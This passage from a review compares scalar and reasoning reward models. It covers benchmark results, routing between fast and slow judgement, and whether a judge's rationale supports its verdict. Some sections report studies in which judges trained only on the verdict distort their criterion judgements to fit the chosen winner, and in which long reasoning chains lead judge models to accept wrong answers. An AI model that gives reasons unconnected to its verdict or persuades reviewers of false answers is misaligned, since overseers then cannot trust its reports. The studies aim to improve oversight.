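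At 8 billion parameters, the scalar Skywork model beats the reasoning judge on two of the three benchmarks and trails it by 5.6 points on RM-Bench. Skywork had about a thousand times as much training data. More data can therefore make up for much of what a single pass lacks, at least on problems as short as the ones in these benchmarks. This is compatible with the theory, which allows a fixed-depth model to be right on all inputs up to some length.

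Jiao and colleagues report an average of 84.2 for their 14B model, and Wu and colleagues report 84.3 for the 8B version of their model that combines both modes. These averages can't be compared because the first includes RMB and the second includes JudgeBench. The base models and training data also differ.

Some small reasoning judges do much worse than scalar models of similar size. JudgeLRM-7B averaged 64.3 per cent on Jiao and colleagues' three benchmarks, compared with 73.9 for the scalar InternLM2-7B-reward. Jiao and colleagues conclude that reasoning clearly helps only above 14 billion parameters. But their own 8B model averaged 82.6, higher than any scalar model in their table, and Wu and colleagues' 4B reasoning judge beat the 4B Skywork model on RM-Bench. The earlier judges' weak results may be due more to their training than to their size.

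A reward model can also combine written reasoning with a scalar score. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), a generator writes a reasoning trace, and a scalar model reads the trace and scores the response. This system, LatentRM, isn't limited to a single pass, although its output is one number. Training rewards the generator for traces that help the scalar model predict the preference labels. LatentRM generally matched or beat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters on RM-Bench and on a second benchmark of correctness.

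### Reasoning only on uncertain cases

In Wu and colleagues' model, the one-token and reasoning judges share weights. To judge quickly, the model reads the question and both responses, then outputs "A" or "B" as its first token. If the software appends the word "tie" to the prompt, the model writes out its reasoning before it chooses.

The software decides when to use slow judgement by measuring confidence in two ways. The first is the gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B". The second checks how much probability has gone to other tokens. Slow judgement starts only if both measures fall below their thresholds, which are averages over training examples that the fast mode got right. For the 8B model, the threshold for the gap is 0.642. With probabilities of 0.75 and 0.20, the gap is 0.55, so the case goes to slow judgement if the second measure is also below its threshold.

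Using slow judgement for only some cases reduced the number of tokens by 39 per cent on RewardBench but only 6 per cent on JudgeBench, with almost no change in accuracy. The model used slow judgement in about 90 per cent of cases on JudgeBench and 61 per cent across all three benchmarks. The slow mode could have corrected 1,523 of the fast mode's errors. The software sent 96 per cent of these cases to the slow mode and missed 64, in which the fast judgement was confident but wrong.

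The saving matters because generating tokens one at a time is slow. On Qwen3-8B, a fast judgement took 0.12 seconds and a slow one took 27 seconds.

Wu and colleagues also found that on JudgeBench, only the slow mode was right in 25.7 per cent of cases and only the fast mode in 18.1 per cent. Choosing the right mode every time would give 90.3 per cent accuracy, which they take to mean that better selection could bring large gains. But two judges with accuracies of 65.1 and 72.4 per cent and unrelated errors would have about the same ceiling, since both would be wrong in 0.349 × 0.276, or about 10 per cent, of cases. The disagreements may therefore be mostly chance, in which case no selection method could predict which mode to trust.

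Zhang and colleagues' router, RACER, chooses between reasoning and non-reasoning modes before either has run. It takes a numerical summary of the question and responses as input, and is trained to maximise accuracy within a compute limit. Because real questions may differ from the training data, training prepares it for an unfavourable mix by giving extra weight to examples with low accuracy or high compute use. On data like its training set, RACER matched or exceeded the accuracy of always reasoning with about half the compute.

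### Testing the depth explanation

If reasoning helps because it adds serial steps, it should help with mathematics, code and logic, and do little for style, tone or recall. The two modes of Wu and colleagues' model can be compared directly, with accuracy given in per cent.

| Benchmark and category | 4B, one token | 4B, reasoning | 8B, one token | 8B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench: chat | 75.8 | 76.6 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
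| RM-Bench: mathematics | 73.1 | 87.2 | 75.7 | 89.4 |
| RM-Bench: code | 61.8 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 75.8 |
| RM-Bench: safety | 92.1 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| JudgeBench: knowledge | 63.6 | 58.0 | 62.6 | 61.9 |
| JudgeBench: reasoning | 66.8 | 77.0 | 58.6 | 77.6 |
| JudgeBench: mathematics | 75.4 | 82.1 | 78.4 | 82.1 |
| JudgeBench: coding | 65.5 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 81.0 |

The pattern fits the prediction well. Reasoning added 4 to 19 points in mathematics, code and logic, at most 1.4 in chat and safety, and nothing in knowledge. Part of the gap may come from training, because the slow mode had an extra stage of reinforcement learning that left the fast mode almost unchanged.

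In Jayarao and colleagues' study, thinking raised the 4B model's Chat Hard score from 60.1 to 78.8 per cent, nearly as large a gain as in Reasoning. Wu and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-4B, to judge with one token, and it reached 78.2 per cent in Chat Hard. In Reasoning it reached 86.8 per cent, about halfway between the untrained model's scores without thinking (77.1) and with thinking (96.1). The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts, but it suggests that a model can learn to achieve in a single pass most of what thinking added in Chat Hard and only part of what it added in mathematics and code.

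Training data could also explain the pattern across categories. Zhang and colleagues point out that open models usually learn to reason from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. A model may reason better about the subjects it was trained on. Results by category can't separate this effect of training from the effect of depth.

If added depth explains the advantage of reasoning, that advantage should grow with the number of dependent steps in the check. None of these studies sorts its results by number of steps. RM-Bench does have easy, normal and hard pairs, but the levels reflect style. In a hard pair, the wrong response has the more elaborate formatting. The 8B model gained 10.1 points from reasoning on easy pairs and 5.9 on hard ones, but this difference doesn't show how the gain varies with the length of the check.

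The RM-Bench levels help explain one weakness of scalar models. INF-ORM fell from 91.8 per cent on easy pairs to 44.8 on hard ones, so it often gave a higher score to the better-looking response. Wu and colleagues' one-token judge, which also uses a single pass, scored 79.4 on easy pairs and 81.5 on hard ones. Judging in one pass therefore doesn't have to produce INF-ORM's bias towards style. However, the one-token judge has the advantage that it receives both responses together, while a scalar model scores each separately.

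Some evidence on token budgets comes from OpenAI's o3-mini, which has settings for how much it reasons before answering. Wu and colleagues report its JudgeBench accuracy at each setting.

| Reasoning effort | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| Medium | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 |
| High | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |

Going from low to high effort added 20 points in reasoning and 17 in coding, compared with 4 or 5 in knowledge and mathematics. Except for mathematics, this is roughly what the depth explanation predicts. The samples are small, though, and the coding gain comes from only seven of JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs. A longer chain also lets the model try a second approach or correct a mistake, which would help even if the check needed little depth.

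Generating more text doesn't always improve a reward model's verdicts. Jiao and colleagues trained versions of their 14B model with one, two, three and four turns, and the two-turn version did best. They suspect that repeated rereading leads the model to invent errors. The third and fourth turns may also not have added any intermediate results that the verdict needed.

### Whether the rationale supports the verdict

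GRPO rewards an entire judgement based on its final verdict, so a false statement in the rationale gets the same credit as a true one if the verdict is right. This happens often because there are only two possible verdicts. *OmniVerifier-C1*, a 2026 paper by Liu, Zhang and colleagues on models that check images, contrasts this with mathematics problems, which have so many possible answers that a right one usually requires coherent reasoning. A judge, however, can rely on a superficial cue and still be right much of the time.

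*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how training a model only on its final verdict affects the rest of its judgement. The models list criteria, compare two responses on each one, and then choose a winner. The researchers tested them on HelpSteer3, a dataset with written feedback from people, and used another language model to turn that feedback into reference criteria and judgements.

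| Training | Right verdict | Agreement with human criteria | Right judgement on matching criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Then reinforcement learning on the verdict alone | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
| Then reinforcement learning with STEP-GRM | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict made the reasoning reward model's verdicts more accurate but its reasons for them less accurate. As training went on, the model increasingly distorted its judgements on individual criteria to fit the winner it chose.

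Chen and colleagues' remedy, STEP-GRM, adds a reward for the judge's individual judgements. A separate probe model receives the question, the responses and one criterion, but not the rest of the rationale or the verdict. It rates A better, B better or the two tied on that criterion. Suppose the judge correctly picks A overall and rates it better on all four of its criteria. The probe gives the same rating on two, a tie on the third and B on the fourth. The judge then gets a reward of 1 for its verdict and 0.5 out of 1 for its judgements on the criteria. STEP-GRM also uses reference criteria during training to guide which criteria the judge writes.

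These changes raised the 4B model's average score on RewardBench and RM-Bench from 78.3 to 79.7 per cent. The quality of its reasons improved much more, but models from the same Qwen family wrote the training judgements, served as the probe and prepared the test references. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect agreement with that family's tendencies.

Accurate reasons still don't prove that the verdict depends on them. A judge could pick the winner while reading the responses, then write true statements that had no influence on the choice. One could test for this by reversing some of the judgements in a finished rationale and checking whether the verdict changes. This also matters for the depth explanation, because the written steps add no serial computation to the verdict if the model settled on a winner before writing them.

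Meta-verification is another way to train the rationale as well as the verdict. It checks the verifier's critique, so a verifier that correctly rejects a solution but invents the error doesn't get full credit. Liu and colleagues credit the idea to DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 mathematics model whose developers used it to train the verifier to make more faithful and reliable judgements. If the critique points to a specific error, the meta-verifier has an easier task than the verifier because it only has to examine that part of the solution. It can still be wrong, and if it shares the verifier's blind spots, it will approve the same false critiques.

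Liu and colleagues' verifier splits an image prompt into questions, such as whether an object is present or in the right place, and training rewards each answer separately. It scored 68.4 per cent on a test of visual checking, compared with 67.2 for a verifier trained on overall true-or-false verdicts. The difference is small, but one can check each answer individually.

### What a person can check

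A score of 0.12 from a scalar reward model shows a human overseer that the model rated an answer poorly, but not why. A reasoning reward model can give a rationale such as "line 5 swaps places 2 and 5 instead of 3 and 5", which the overseer can check by looking at that line. If the claim is false, the overseer has evidence that the model is unreliable.

A judge's approval of a solution is harder to check than its criticism, because one real error can be enough to reject the solution, while accepting it requires every necessary step to be right. An overseer who reads "all steps are correct" has to trust the judge or check the whole solution. A rationale that recalculates each step is more helpful, because the overseer can spot-check the calculations and estimate how often the judge is wrong.

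Reasoning can also make wrong answers more convincing, at least to other models. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested seven judge models on answers to factual questions, with and without the reasoning chains. Of the answers, 35.6 per cent were right. When shown the chains, all seven judges accepted more answers and were right less often. GLM4-Z1-32B accepted about 23 per cent of the wrong answers without the chains and 75 per cent with them. People may react differently, and none of the studies described here measured whether human reviewers catch more errors when they see a rationale.

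The tone of a rationale is a poor guide to its quality. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) labelled about 15,000 reasoning traces from models solving problems. Expressions of doubt, hypothesis testing and self-correction were far more common in traces from models trained to reason than in those from ordinary models. But traces containing doubt were less likely to end in a right answer, and hypothesis testing made almost no difference. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was a much better sign. Among text-only traces with this trait, 99.6 per cent reached the right answer, though that figure is probably inflated because the model that labelled the traces was given the correct answers. Human overseers often don't have those answers, so they have to check the specific claims in a rationale.
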